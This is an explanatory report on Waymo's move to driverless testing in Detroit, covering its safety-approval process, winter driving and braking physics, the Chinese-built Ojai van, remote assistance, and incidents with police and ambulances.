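| Cybersecurity | It has dealt with serious weaknesses that attackers could exploit | Searches for threats and vulnerabilities |
| Verification and validation | The system meets its written requirements | Measurable tests tied to each requirement |
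| Collision avoidance | The car responds well when somebody else creates a danger | Conflict scenarios, compared with a model of an attentive driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crash rates compare acceptably with a human benchmark | Real and simulated collisions and near misses |
| Impeded progress | Bad stops, breakdowns in service and slow driving stay within target rates | Predicted frequency and duration of such events |
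| Traffic rules | The car follows the local rules reliably | Scenario tests, road monitoring or equivalent simulation |
| Vulnerable road users | Behavior near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists is good enough | Review of notable events from all the criteria |
| High-severity situations | Tests cover the foreseeable ways of causing serious injury | Scenario results and the rate at which new dangers turn up |
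| Conservative severity estimates | Staff have assessed each reported bug by its worst plausible result | Bugs from road driving and simulation |
| Risk management | Anything above "very low" risk has been reviewed and is on schedule for resolution | Gaps between intended and expected behavior |
| Field safety | Waymo can detect new dangers in service and act on them | Continuous monitoring of the fleet |

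The evidence comes from public roads, closed courses and simulation. Waymo needs all three partly because serious crashes are rare. In June, it estimated that a typical human driver would have had roughly 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injuries over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. A few months of supervised driving in Detroit probably covered far fewer miles, so even a perfect record could not have shown that such crashes would be rare there.

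Simulation fills part of the gap. Waymo uses "closed-loop" simulation, in which other road users react to the car. In a simple replay of a recorded trip, the other cars would repeat their recorded movements even if the simulated Waymo braked. Engineers can also change the weather or the time of day in a recorded scene. Another AI system, the Critic, searches the simulated and real trips for bad driving. Waymo uses the failures as new training material, and the software must then pass the tests again.

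### Who signs off

Each evaluation method has an owner, who writes a report on the proposed release and recommends targets. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves the targets and the release. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation cycle, which should make it harder to lower one after seeing a disappointing result.

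No formula combines the twelve results, and no criterion automatically overrides the others. Favarò and colleagues call the final judgment a "qualitative aggregation". This allows experts to notice a danger that an average would hide, but they could also talk themselves into approving a launch.

The Safety Board can also limit its approval by excluding certain operating conditions, capping the fleet's mileage, dividing the permitted miles among cities, and introducing the release gradually. The decision to empty the driver's seats in Detroit was therefore probably an approval of a particular version of the software there, for a limited number of miles. Separate reviews cover local operations and incident response. *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* quotes the company's promise to admit riders only after it has "properly validated" the technology and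 its local operations are ready.

Waymo also maintains a safety case, a structured argument that its cars are safe enough, with evidence for each claim. *Building a credible case for safety* (Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues) describes it as a formal explanation of how a company reached that conclusion. It has to cover the equipment, the driving behavior and the daily operation of the service. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) explains that Waymo tests whether the argument and its criteria would establish safety, and whether the evidence is reliable and representative enough to support them. For Detroit, the second test would include whether results from Phoenix or San Francisco apply to the city's streets.

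Different people write the safety case and run the evaluations, and another reviewer checks the safety case for bias. But they all work inside the company, and the safety case covers whether the process is sound, which is not quite the same as an outsider checking its results.

### A pedestrian near Ford Field

Tretter told Schwab that Waymo would focus first on the blocks around Little Caesars Arena, the Comerica Park baseball stadium and Ford Field, where the Detroit Lions play. The company therefore has good reason to prepare for fans stepping into the street from between parked SUVs.

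The map can include the nearby crosswalks but not the fan. Until the fan emerges, the car's best protection is to slow down. Waymo (2021) gave the example of a blind curve, where the software reduces speed because the sensors can't see around it, and the same reasoning should apply to a row of tall parked cars. Braking from 15 miles an hour takes a little over a third of the distance needed from 25. Once the fan comes into view, the software has to recognize a pedestrian, predict the fan's next few steps and choose between braking and steering. The validation layer can reject a swerve that would hit somebody else.

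In testing, Waymo can repeat the scene with a faster pedestrian, a narrower gap or a car close behind. The collision-avoidance criterion compares the result with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and looking at the danger. This is a demanding comparison, since many real drivers on a game night are tired, distracted or drunk. But Waymo grades scenarios in groups, so the car could do worse than the model driver with this fan and the group could still pass if good results in other scenarios offset the bad one.

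The other criteria could also catch the problem. The predicted crash rate accounts for how often such encounters happen. The review of vulnerable road users collects pedestrian events from every kind of test, and the high-severity assessment checks whether the list of dangerous scenarios includes this one. If a specialist had to brake for a fan during the summer, staff should have graded the fault by the injury it might plausibly have caused, even if nobody was hurt. A remaining risk above "very low" would then have needed senior review and a deadline.

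The Safety Board could respond by delaying the release or limiting where and how much the cars drive. If it approved the release, the fleet's monitoring staff would look for similar near misses and could recommend suspending part or all of the service. Local experience may matter. Specialists were in the cars for most or all of the 2026 baseball season but only the opening weeks of the football season, so Waymo's software had driven around few Lions crowds when the company removed the specialists.

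### Who checks Waymo's work

One objection to this process is that Waymo chooses the safety criteria, sets the thresholds and judges the results itself. Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, and Waymo has published no results from its Detroit tests. Outsiders know what kinds of evidence the Safety Board considers, but not how many miles the cars drove in Detroit, how often specialists took over, or how close Waymo came to failing any criterion.

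The technology has a similar problem. The driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same AI model, even though Waymo built the Critic so that the driving software would not be "grading its own homework". If that model represents some kind of pedestrian poorly, the car might respond wrongly to the person, the simulator might not reproduce the danger, and the Critic might overlook the mistake. Human reviewers and real incidents reduce this risk but cannot catch everything. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because they slowed at flooded roads but did not stop, according to The National Law Review. Their software had presumably passed Waymo's review.

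Waymo's answer is partly that no other developer had described its safety process in this much detail. It also says it hopes the criteria will help regulators write common standards. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure and then on minimum scores. That is a reasonable order for writing a national standard, but Waymo could publish its own current targets without waiting for one. They also cite other papers that explain how Waymo sets some of its benchmarks, but these don't help explain the Detroit decision.

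Its stronger answer is that the predictions can be checked afterward against crash records. If the review regularly approved unsafe software, the harm should eventually appear in the records from more than 200 million driverless miles. Outside researchers can check much of that data, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has done so. However, Waymo's September analysis covered five metropolitan areas and did not include Detroit, where driverless testing had not yet begun.

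An outside audit could examine the decision before there is a crash record to judge it by. It is unclear whether anyone independent has audited Waymo's approval for Detroit. Ullrich and colleagues are independent academics, but they analyzed the published method, not the company's internal evidence. A useful audit would need access to the targets and test results as well as the procedures. With the procedures alone, an auditor could confirm that the Safety Board met and followed its rules, but could not tell whether a car would stop for the fan near Ford Field.

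## The vehicles and the Michigan winter

Waymo took the specialists out of its Detroit cars in early October, well before winter. It runs two kinds of vehicle in the city and designed only one of them for heavy snow.

### The Jaguar and the Ojai

The older vehicle, the Jaguar I-PACE, is a white electric SUV that uses the fifth generation of the Waymo Driver. The newer one, the Ojai, is a boxy electric van that uses the sixth. The Ojai was originally called the Zeekr RT, and Tretter still used that name in December 2025 when he told Schwab that Detroit would get both vehicles.

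| | Jaguar I-PACE | Ojai |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo Driver | Fifth generation | Sixth generation |
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 |
| Radars | 6 | 6 |
| Intended winter conditions | Cold and light snow | Severe winter weather |
| Estimated cost, fully equipped | $140,000–$150,000 | $60,000–$70,000 |

The sensor counts come from Electrek. The Ojai has fewer than half as many cameras, but each captures 17 megapixels, and Waymo (2026) says it would need more of them at 5 or 8 megapixels. Because each camera covers more of the view, a blocked lens probably matters more. Waymo (2024) gives the sensors' range as up to 500 meters, well beyond the three football fields it has quoted elsewhere, but neither figure is for falling snow.

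Keeping the sensors clear is therefore a large part of the new design. Tretter compared each sensor to a small windshield, with a heater to melt ice, a wiper, and washer fluid for grime and road salt. Robert Chen, Waymo's product lead for weather, told Hawkins (2025) in *Is Waymo ready for winter?* that all the sensors have stronger heaters, but he mentioned small wipers only for the lidar on the roof. Waymo can change the cleaning equipment to suit the climate, so an Ojai in Detroit may differ from one in Phoenix.

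The costs in the table are estimates by Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, quoted in the Arizona Daily Star (2026). Waymo does not disclose its own figures. Abuelsamid thinks the sixth-generation system costs about half as much as the fifth, and the van itself is much cheaper than the Jaguar. If he is right, Waymo saves $70,000 to $90,000 on each vehicle, or $21 million to $27 million on a fleet of 300.

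### Which one runs driverless in Detroit

Waymo has not said which of the two runs driverless in Detroit. The Arizona Daily Star reported that the company had both there when driverless testing began, but did not say which had empty driver's seats.

The driverless cars in Detroit are more likely Ojais than Jaguars. Waymo announced in February 2026 that it was beginning driverless operations with the sixth-generation system, and Denver, the closest comparison, got Ojais. In *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*, Chuang (2026) reported in August that dozens of the vans had been carrying employees around Denver for more than a month and had often made other trips with nobody inside. It would also make little sense to spend the autumn testing Jaguars if they might have to stay parked in heavy snow. Still, Jaguars have driven without a human in other cities for years, and Waymo could be using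 both.

People downtown could help settle this by noting the model of any car they see with an empty driver's seat. The Ojai is a pale blue van, though Waymo began road-testing a silver version in October.

### Snow on the sensors and in the air

In Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?*, Frances Zhu, who studies autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, explained that snow, ice and slush stick to sensor housings and can block or weaken what the sensors receive. Waymo uses heaters, wipers and washers to keep the sensors clear. They have to work for hours at a time, because a driverless car has nobody aboard who can get out and scrape off what they miss. If a camera's view is limited, Waymo relies on lidar and radar, which can detect a truck but not the color of a traffic light.

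Falling snow can interfere with lidar even when the housing is clean. A snowflake can reflect part of a laser pulse early, so the computer receives points where there is no obstacle and fewer points from a pedestrian behind the snow. In MPR News' *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis* (2025), a Minnesota researcher said that lidar works less well in active snowfall and that Waymo will probably suspend service beyond some threshold.

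Waymo says it has redesigned how its lidar illuminates a scene and processes the returns, so that it penetrates bad weather better. It has also written new radar software for rain and snow. Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Hawkins that cameras would have a lot of trouble with blowing snow and that radar would help. An expert quoted by Smart Cities Dive said that at least one type of sensor can generally get through any weather. The car may still need more than one, because radar can detect a vehicle ahead through thick snow but cannot read a temporary road sign.

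### Streets that no longer match the map

When snow covers the lane markings, the car can still locate them using its map, as long as the lidar detects buildings and other fixed shapes. This is an advantage over a human driver who has never been on the street.

After a snowstorm, the painted lane may not be the right place to drive, because people follow the tire tracks or the strip that the plow has cleared, which can straddle two mapped lanes. A Waymo that kept strictly to its map would then be out of line with the other traffic. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) says the software also draws on other road users' behavior. Zhu is concerned about partly covered and unevenly plowed roads, where human drivers use subtle cues, such as the edge of a curb, that AI has difficulty detecting.

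Snow can also cover signs. Koopman pointed out that a person can recognize a stop sign when only a third of it is visible, while software may fail if it wasn't trained on partly hidden signs. Waymo's map already contains the permanent stop signs, so the greater danger is probably a snow-covered sign that a road crew put up that morning.

Snowbanks narrow lanes, bury curbs and can hide a person about to cross. Waymo says its cars already detect snowbanks and steer around them. *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the company was less satisfied with where the cars stopped for passengers. A rider who arrives beside a snowbank can tap a "pull ahead" button or ask support staff to have the car moved. That is a reasonable fix for someone who can walk a few yards through slush, but less so for a wheelchair user if the whole curb is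 buried.

### Stopping on packed snow

However well the software drives, it cannot stop a car faster than the road's grip allows. The braking distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the car's speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between tires and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 32.2 feet per second squared. Assume a friction coefficient of 0.7 for dry asphalt and 0.2 for packed snow. These are typical round values, and the real ones vary with the tires and the temperature. At 25 miles an hour, or 36.67 feet per second, the results are:

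- dry asphalt: 36.67² / (2 × 0.7 × 32.2) ≈ 30 feet
- packed snow: 36.67² / (2 × 0.2 × 32.2) ≈ 104 feet

Suppose a football fan steps into the street near Ford Field, 50 feet ahead of the car, and the system takes half a second to react. The car travels 18 feet before it starts to brake. On dry asphalt it stops in a total of 48 feet, just short of the fan. On packed snow it would need about 123 feet, so if it couldn't steer around the fan, it would hit them at about 21 miles an hour. To brake to a stop within 30 feet on the snow, the car would have to be going about 13 miles an hour when it began to brake.

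Waymo says its software can distinguish between snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and that it reduces speed and adjusts acceleration and braking when it detects low traction. Waymo gives no friction values or speeds, so outsiders cannot check how fast a car would drive on a slippery street.

The method also depends on detecting the slippery surface before the car needs to stop on it. Zhu called black ice "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors". Chen told Hawkins that even the fifth-generation system could handle it, citing freezing weather in Austin. Both may be right if the car handles black ice mostly by responding well once its wheels begin to slip, but by then it may be too late for the fan. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, which is plausible for ice, the braking distance from 25 miles an hour is about 209 feet.

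A car that finds a slippery patch can warn the rest of the fleet, which helps most where many Waymos use the same streets. If the Detroit fleet is still small, hours may pass between one Waymo and the next at a given corner, and the surface can change in that time.

### The evidence from snow

Waymo (2017) announced that in Michigan it would study how its sensors work in wet, cold weather and teach its cars to handle skids on icy, unplowed roads. By October 2025 its cars had covered "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, in places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula, upstate New York and the Sierra Nevada. It is unclear how many of those miles the software drove.

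Those miles are useful for finding faults, but they are far too few to measure the risk of a serious crash. Waymo expected a typical human to have about one such crash over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, and even 90,000 miles would be only a sixtieth of that. Chen told Hawkins that snowy conditions often make up less than 5% of Waymo's driving data, and the rarer kinds only a fraction of a percent.

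The company makes up for some of this with closed courses and simulation. On a closed course it can make a car lose traction on ice without endangering anyone. In simulation it can keep testing winter driving through the summer and try events it has rarely met, such as the exceptional snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025. It also produces more training material with AI models that distinguish wet, powdery and slushy snow. But realistic simulation depends on data from real roads. If Waymo has few recordings of how slush behaves on a half-plowed street, its simulated slush may be wrong in ways that nobody notices until a car drives through real slush.

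The winter of 2025–26 was a chance to collect more winter driving data. Waymo planned to have its sixth-generation system on Detroit's streets, according to DBusiness' *Waymo to Bring its Autonomous Vehicle Service to Metro Detroit in 2026* (2025). Denver should have been the other main test, but it had its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century. In Fish's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (2026), Waymo argued that this mattered little because what one vehicle learns benefits the whole fleet, and other cities had provided lake-effect snow and freezing rain. This argument is good for grip and sensors, which work the same way everywhere, but weaker for local habits such as which streets a city plows first and where it piles the snow. Waymo itself said it was still learning how each city responds.

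In March 2026 Waymo released footage of its vehicles in snow in six cities, including Detroit and Denver. Hunt noted that the Philadelphia clip showed a freshly plowed street with a light dusting, while conditions in Detroit, Denver and New York looked harder. The clips are evidence that the vehicles can drive on snowy streets, but they don't indicate how often the vehicles fail, because Waymo chose the clips and a person was still in the driver's seat in Detroit.

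Denver, where public rides began in September, is Waymo's first commercial city with substantial snow. It averages about 56 inches a year, compared with under five in Nashville, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. When the service opened, Waymo did not say whether the cars would drive in snow, and it was still testing them in winter conditions on November 23, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). City officials told a council committee in November that Waymo had 60 vehicles in Denver, Denver7 reported. How those vehicles perform this winter will probably be the best available guide to how Waymo's cars will handle winter in Detroit.

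### When the cars stay parked

Waymo monitors forecasts, official alerts and live conditions to decide when to pause for weather, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Some of the live information comes from the cars, which Waymo (2022) described using as moving weather stations to map where conditions are getting better or worse. Chen said that Waymo may pause when the roads are unsafe and most people are staying at home, and that the threshold differs by city because light snow disrupts some cities far more than others.

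Flooding has caused most of the recent pauses in service, which have sometimes come too late. In April 2026 floodwater in San Antonio swept an empty Waymo into a creek. The next month a Waymo in Atlanta drove a journalist through flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded, and the company suspended service in six southern cities. On November 18 it stopped service in the San Francisco Bay Area during heavy rain. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* described one car blocking a flooded intersection that day and another disabled on a flooded boulevard.

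The following week, Waymo acted sooner. After several days of talks with San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, it paused service at 4 a.m. on November 23, before the forecast storms arrived. It said this would keep roads clear for emergency crews. Waymo should be able to do the same before an ordinary snowstorm in Detroit, because forecasters can usually predict one. Freezing rain and black ice come with less warning. A car already on the road when conditions worsen has to stop somewhere safe by itself, which Waymo has compared to a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass. On a narrow street in a snowstorm, the stopped car could block a plow.

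TNW reports that European Union regulators approve a car's weather limits as part of its operating conditions, and a car that reaches a limit must carry out a minimum-risk maneuver. Michigan lets the company set the limits. One of the Minnesota researchers who spoke to MPR News suggested that a state could order something like the ground stops that keep planes at the airport in bad weather. Detroit could not impose such an order on a robotaxi network before 2028, though its mayor could call Waymo, as Lurie did.

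Pauses also make a winter record harder to interpret. If Waymo reaches March without a crash, the cars may have driven well in snow, or Waymo may have kept them off the road on snowy days. In cities with public service, riders can look for signs of a pause in the app. Before an ice storm in January, Waymo told Atlanta riders to check it for availability, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. Detroit has no public service yet, so residents cannot tell when Waymo has paused. The most useful figure the company could publish is the number of driverless miles its cars have driven there on snow-covered roads.

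### A Chinese-built van in Detroit

The Ojai, which has the better winter equipment, is a van from Zeekr, which belongs to the Chinese carmaker Geely. That would be contentious in any American city, and it is more so in Detroit, the historic center of the country's car industry.

Waymo justifies the van mostly on cost and supply. Even after tariffs, which are 100% on Chinese electric vehicles, the Ojai is significantly cheaper than the Jaguar. Waymo also needs a steady supply of vans because it is expanding its Arizona plant toward a capacity of tens of thousands of vehicles a year. The Ojai is also better suited to snow than the Jaguars already on Detroit's streets.

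The main federal restriction is a January 2025 Commerce Department rule on certain software and hardware linked to China or Russia in connected vehicles, which are vehicles that exchange data with outside networks. It applies to software starting with model year 2027 and to hardware starting with model year 2030. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had warned that somebody in Beijing might disable thousands of Chinese connected cars at once.

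Zeekr supplies the vans without connectivity hardware or driving sensors, and Waymo installs its own, according to TheBlaze's opinion column *Washington blocked Polestar. So why are Chinese-built robotaxis on American streets?* (2026). Waymo says that the finished cars contain no Chinese software, that Zeekr cannot communicate with them or update them, and that it gives Zeekr no passenger data. It also says its vehicles undergo rigorous security audits.

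If all of that is true, it addresses Raimondo's scenario and most of the worry about spying. The column's best objection concerns the rest of the van, where electronic control units manage functions such as braking and the battery. Waymo's computer controls when the van brakes, but its commands still go through the van's own systems. Missy Cummings, who researches autonomous vehicles at George Mason University, has called for an independent examination of what is inside the vans. It is unclear whether anyone outside Waymo has done one. The column presents no evidence that the vans have sent data to China, and says so, but an inspection would cost little compared with the fleet.

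In June 2026 the government refused to let Polestar, an electric carmaker also linked to Geely, sell vehicles in the United States from model year 2027. Polestar uses connected technology that the rule covers, whereas Waymo says it has replaced the relevant parts. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan congresswoman, argued in a letter about a different carmaker that "supply chain adjustments" could not remove the danger, as IANS reported in *US lawmaker flags China-linked car security risk*. She also argued that state support and excess capacity give China's car industry an unfair advantage. The Ojai's low price even after a 100% tariff fits this argument, although part of Waymo's saving comes from its own cheaper sensors.

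The local grievance is partly about jobs that Waymo promised and mostly did not create. In the Deadline Detroit column *Waymo's Motown Launch Is a Giant Diss to GM and Detroit*, Starkman (2025) called the use of Chinese vans a slap in the face after Waymo had promised the city a $13.6 million factory investment and 400 engineering jobs. The factory had a $2 million state grant but closed after creating only a small fraction of those jobs, and Waymo was repaying part of the grant. Fitting out the cars now provides hundreds of jobs in Arizona.

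This is a fair complaint about Waymo's promises but a weaker argument against the Ojai in particular, because going back to the Jaguar would not bring the work to Detroit either. Starkman also blames General Motors, which built cars for its robotaxi company, Cruise, at a Detroit factory before closing the business.

Congress may write the restrictions into law and extend them through the Connected Vehicle Security Act, sponsored in the Senate by Elissa Slotkin of Michigan and Bernie Moreno of Ohio. Ward and Desrochers reported in *China car ban at the 'one yard line' in Congress* that by late November the sponsors had won over much of the car industry and hoped for a Senate voice vote in December. Business Today's *US lawmakers move to block Chinese automakers from roads until 2042* reported in early December that the revised text would bar sales by carmakers with Chinese ownership of 20%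 or more, a threshold that would fall to 15% in 2030. The United Auto Workers union supports the bill.

Zeekr would seem to fail that test however little Chinese technology remained in the finished car. IANS's *US senators seek permanent Chinese car ban* explained that an earlier version exempted some testing by American companies. But a paid robotaxi service is hard to describe as testing. The most obvious replacement is the Hyundai Ioniq 5, a South Korean electric car on which Waymo has been testing the sixth-generation system. Waymo would have to put the Ioniq 5 through its safety review before using it without a driver, including in snow.

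## Stopped cars, police signals and emergency scenes

Any vehicle Waymo uses in Detroit will sometimes encounter situations its software cannot handle. When no specialist is at the wheel, the car can send a request for advice to remote assistance staff, stop, or wait for a roadside crew to drive it away.

### What remote staff can and cannot do

Ryan McNamara (2026), Waymo's global head of operations, described remote assistance in a letter to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating the industry's use of it. The software starts each exchange by sending a request when it is uncertain. It usually resolves the question before anyone replies. Otherwise an agent answers, on average within seconds, and returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car. Requests range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get around an obstacle. The software can reject the advice. In one of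 Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Agents do not watch the cars between requests for help, so they cannot prevent a mistake when the software rates a wrong decision as likely to be right and therefore sends no request.

Waymo's agents cannot steer or brake its cars. The closest they come to remote driving is using a tool for a car that has stopped in a lane of a high-speed road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training, and it would be of little use on a downtown street with no shoulder.

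Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of then 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. The Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, police and towing, is entirely in the United States. These figures date from February, and it is unclear how many agents Waymo has added as the fleet has grown.

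Seventy agents can support that many cars only if most requests are short. At 400,000 rides a week, Waymo was giving about 2,400 rides an hour, or 34 per agent. If every ride had needed one answer, agents would have had less than two minutes for each.

Waymo's staff can fall behind when many cars need help at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymos stopped at intersections around the city until the company suspended service. Waymo's software can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some cars asked staff to confirm it was safe to proceed, and the company said the surge in requests caused delays. An ice storm could also knock out Detroit's traffic lights.

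Markey's main complaint was secrecy. All seven companies he wrote to refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. McNamara argued that the number of requests is not material, since the software resolves most of them on its own. That is a fair objection to publishing only the number of requests, but Waymo could also publish how many answers from remote staff its cars acted on.

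The senator's office also criticized Waymo for using agents who hold Philippine driver's licenses, and for the longer delay on their connections. A message typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an agent abroad, compared with 150 for an agent in the United States. The extra tenth of a second probably matters little, because agents only give advice and take several seconds to do it. Local knowledge may matter more. Waymo says it trains its overseas agents on local road rules, but a temporary detour after a Lions game could confuse an agent anywhere.

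The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The software can reject bad advice, but it did not do so in that case.

### When a safe stop blocks the street

If neither the software nor the agent can find a way forward, the car is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that this is only the state with the least risk in the circumstances and is not necessarily safe. They were writing about privately owned cars, but the distinction matters at least as much for a robotaxi. A Waymo that stops on Woodward Avenue is less likely to hit anyone, but if an ambulance is behind it, the delay puts the patient at greater risk.

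Patrick Rabbitt, the head of the San Francisco Fire Department, told federal officials that Waymos were often blocking access to his fire stations. "Their default is to freeze," he said, according to AskHoma's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, a repost of a WIRED story from April 2026. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, said that some behavior that had improved was now "backsliding".

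Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why an automated vehicle might have to stop, including sudden ice, roadworks, other people's traffic violations and a lost radio connection. Waymo designs its cars to find a safe place to pull over if they cannot keep a stable link to remote staff. Tens of thousands of people using their phones as they leave Ford Field could strain the mobile network, and it is unclear how reliable Waymo's connection is in such a crowd.

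Kröger and Brettin found that European and American rules and the main industry standards largely leave open what should happen after a driverless car stops. They found no guidance on removing a car with a fault that nobody can clear. They also doubt that a remote operator will always make the right decision, because the operator may suddenly have to handle a complicated scene with incomplete data during an otherwise quiet shift.

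A stopped Waymo car may start again by itself once it can, or the company's roadside assistance staff may have to retrieve it manually (Waymo, 2024). This partly answers Henry Liu's question to Axios about who will move a stopped car in Detroit and with what equipment. A roadside worker, or a police officer with Waymo's permission, can drive the car away if it still works; otherwise, somebody has to bring a flatbed truck. But it is unclear how many roadside workers Waymo has in Detroit, where they wait, or how long one would take to reach Comerica Park through postgame traffic.

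### What a Detroit officer would do

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) gives police and firefighters a procedure for the Jaguar. For a car that is blocking a street, it comes down to these steps:

1. **Identify the car.** It is white, with sensors on the roof and fenders, a blue band around the roof unit and Waymo's name on the side. The officer should note the license plate.
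2. **Contact Waymo.** There is a 24-hour hotline for first responders, and a QR code beside the mirror on each front window that connects a phone to the same staff. The officer gives a name, an agency, the plate and the location, and can ask whether anyone is inside.
3. **Keep the car still.** The software will not drive with a door open, so the officer should open one and leave it open. Waymo can unlock the doors remotely. If someone needs to get in immediately, the advice is to break a window.
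4. **Take control.** The officer asks Waymo's staff to authorize manual mode, either through the hotline or by pressing a disengage button on the steering wheel. If the gear selector then responds, the officer can close the door and drive.
5. **Tow it if it will not drive.** The car should go on a flatbed, with its key inside and its electrical system on. Towing it with its wheels on the road can seriously damage it.

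The fourth step is the weak point. A police officer can get into an ordinary car and move it, but the Jaguar's gear selector and parking brake do not respond to a person until Waymo hands over control. If the hotline is slow, the officer has to wait with a working car they cannot drive. If nobody can reach the company, Waymo's fallback is to move the car by any appropriate means and accept damage to the sensors.

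The system works at least some of the time. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reported from body camera video that a deputy constable drove an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building in May 2026. Moving the car still took an officer away from the emergency. Austin officials said that reaching Waymo's remote staff had sometimes taken longer than before, according to AI Directory.

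Detroit's officers also need to know about the Ojai, which is probably the model they will see with no one in the driver's seat. Waymo publishes a separate guide for it. The Ojai is a van from a different manufacturer than the Jaguar, so its controls and battery cables may not be in the same places.

It is unclear whether anyone in Detroit has practiced any of this on a real car. The city's Ryan Michael said its mobility office had been meeting Waymo regularly to make sure the police and fire departments were prepared, as Kast and Grainer reported, but he did not describe any training. In Coral Gables, Florida, police, firefighters and paramedics have had hands-on training in how to communicate with a car, get inside, disable it and remove it. Gazeta News' *Polícia da Flórida recebe treinamento para lidar com carros sem motorista* (2026) reports that Waymo had trained more than 40,000 emergency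 workers by October, including members of 14 agencies in South Florida. Smart Cities Dive also described a free online course in three modules. Hamtramck has its own police and fire departments, so training in Detroit alone would not cover the whole test area.

Waymo promises in its guide to tell state and local authorities about its driverless areas before it starts operating in them, so Detroit officials should at least know where the cars go.

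### Blocked ambulances and a federal warning

In March 2026 a Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting. Axios called the delay brief, and AI Directory put it at about two minutes. A delay of that length can matter a great deal to someone who is bleeding heavily.

Other incidents show that a seemingly cautious response can cause problems. Waymo designs its cars to find a safe place and pull over when a police car behind them flashes its lights. But in April, a Waymo in South Florida stopped in the roadway after a patrol car turned on its emergency lights, according to Gazeta News. In July, several Waymos stopped on the Venetian Causeway in Miami and caused a backup.

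The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) responded that month with an open letter to developers of driverless cars. NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders, in which cars drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, rejected the description of these failures as "edge cases", the industry's term for situations too rare to design for. He called them a "functional insufficiency", which treats them as a shortcoming in what the system can do.

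The letter named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) said Waymo was clearly the target. The agency had not opened a formal investigation into the issue, and Waymo declined to comment to Axios. Two days after the letter, Raiyn (2026) reported the warning to Detroit listeners in *Detroit Evening Report* on the public radio station WDET.

Waymo has told first responders that it values their feedback, and it usually points to its training program and its low crash rate. Training helps people deal with a stopped car but does not make the car less likely to stop. The crash rate doesn't address the complaint well either, because it doesn't count cars that delay an ambulance without hitting it. Representative Kevin Mullin has introduced a House bill on the problem, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, and his office says companies are not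 giving emergency workers enough information or training.

### The officer behind the traffic

On May 8, 2026, a Waymo stopped at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand, after an officer signaled it to stop. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. Once the intersection looked clear, the car moved off without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

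Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that, according to Waymo's analysis, the software interpreted the signal correctly but dropped the instruction when it could no longer detect the person who had given it. The article adds that Waymo has linked no other collision to the fault.

This is probably the 2026 recall most relevant to downtown Detroit. When a game ends, police often direct traffic by hand, and buses and tall SUVs regularly pass between an officer and the waiting cars. A human driver who loses sight of the officer for a few seconds normally keeps waiting.

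Waymo began sending out a software fix in mid-September, more than four months after the crash, and finished on November 6. It filed the recall, numbered 26E087, on November 19. AutoSpies attributes part of the delay in filing to talks between Waymo and federal regulators about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with the fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently Waymo's whole driverless fleet, so it almost certainly includes the driverless cars in Detroit, whether they are Jaguars or Ojais. Waymo took the human drivers out of its cars there in the first week of October, about halfway through the software update. It may have updated the Detroit cars first, or some of them may have run the old software for part of the football season.

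A good fix has to make the car wait, but also let it move on once an officer's signal no longer applies. Otherwise, the car could stay stopped at the intersection after the officer has left. Waymo has not published how its software determines that an instruction has expired. Austin police complained that Waymos often did not respond to hand signals at all, although the company had told them they would. Detroit's police could test for both problems on a closed street in an afternoon.

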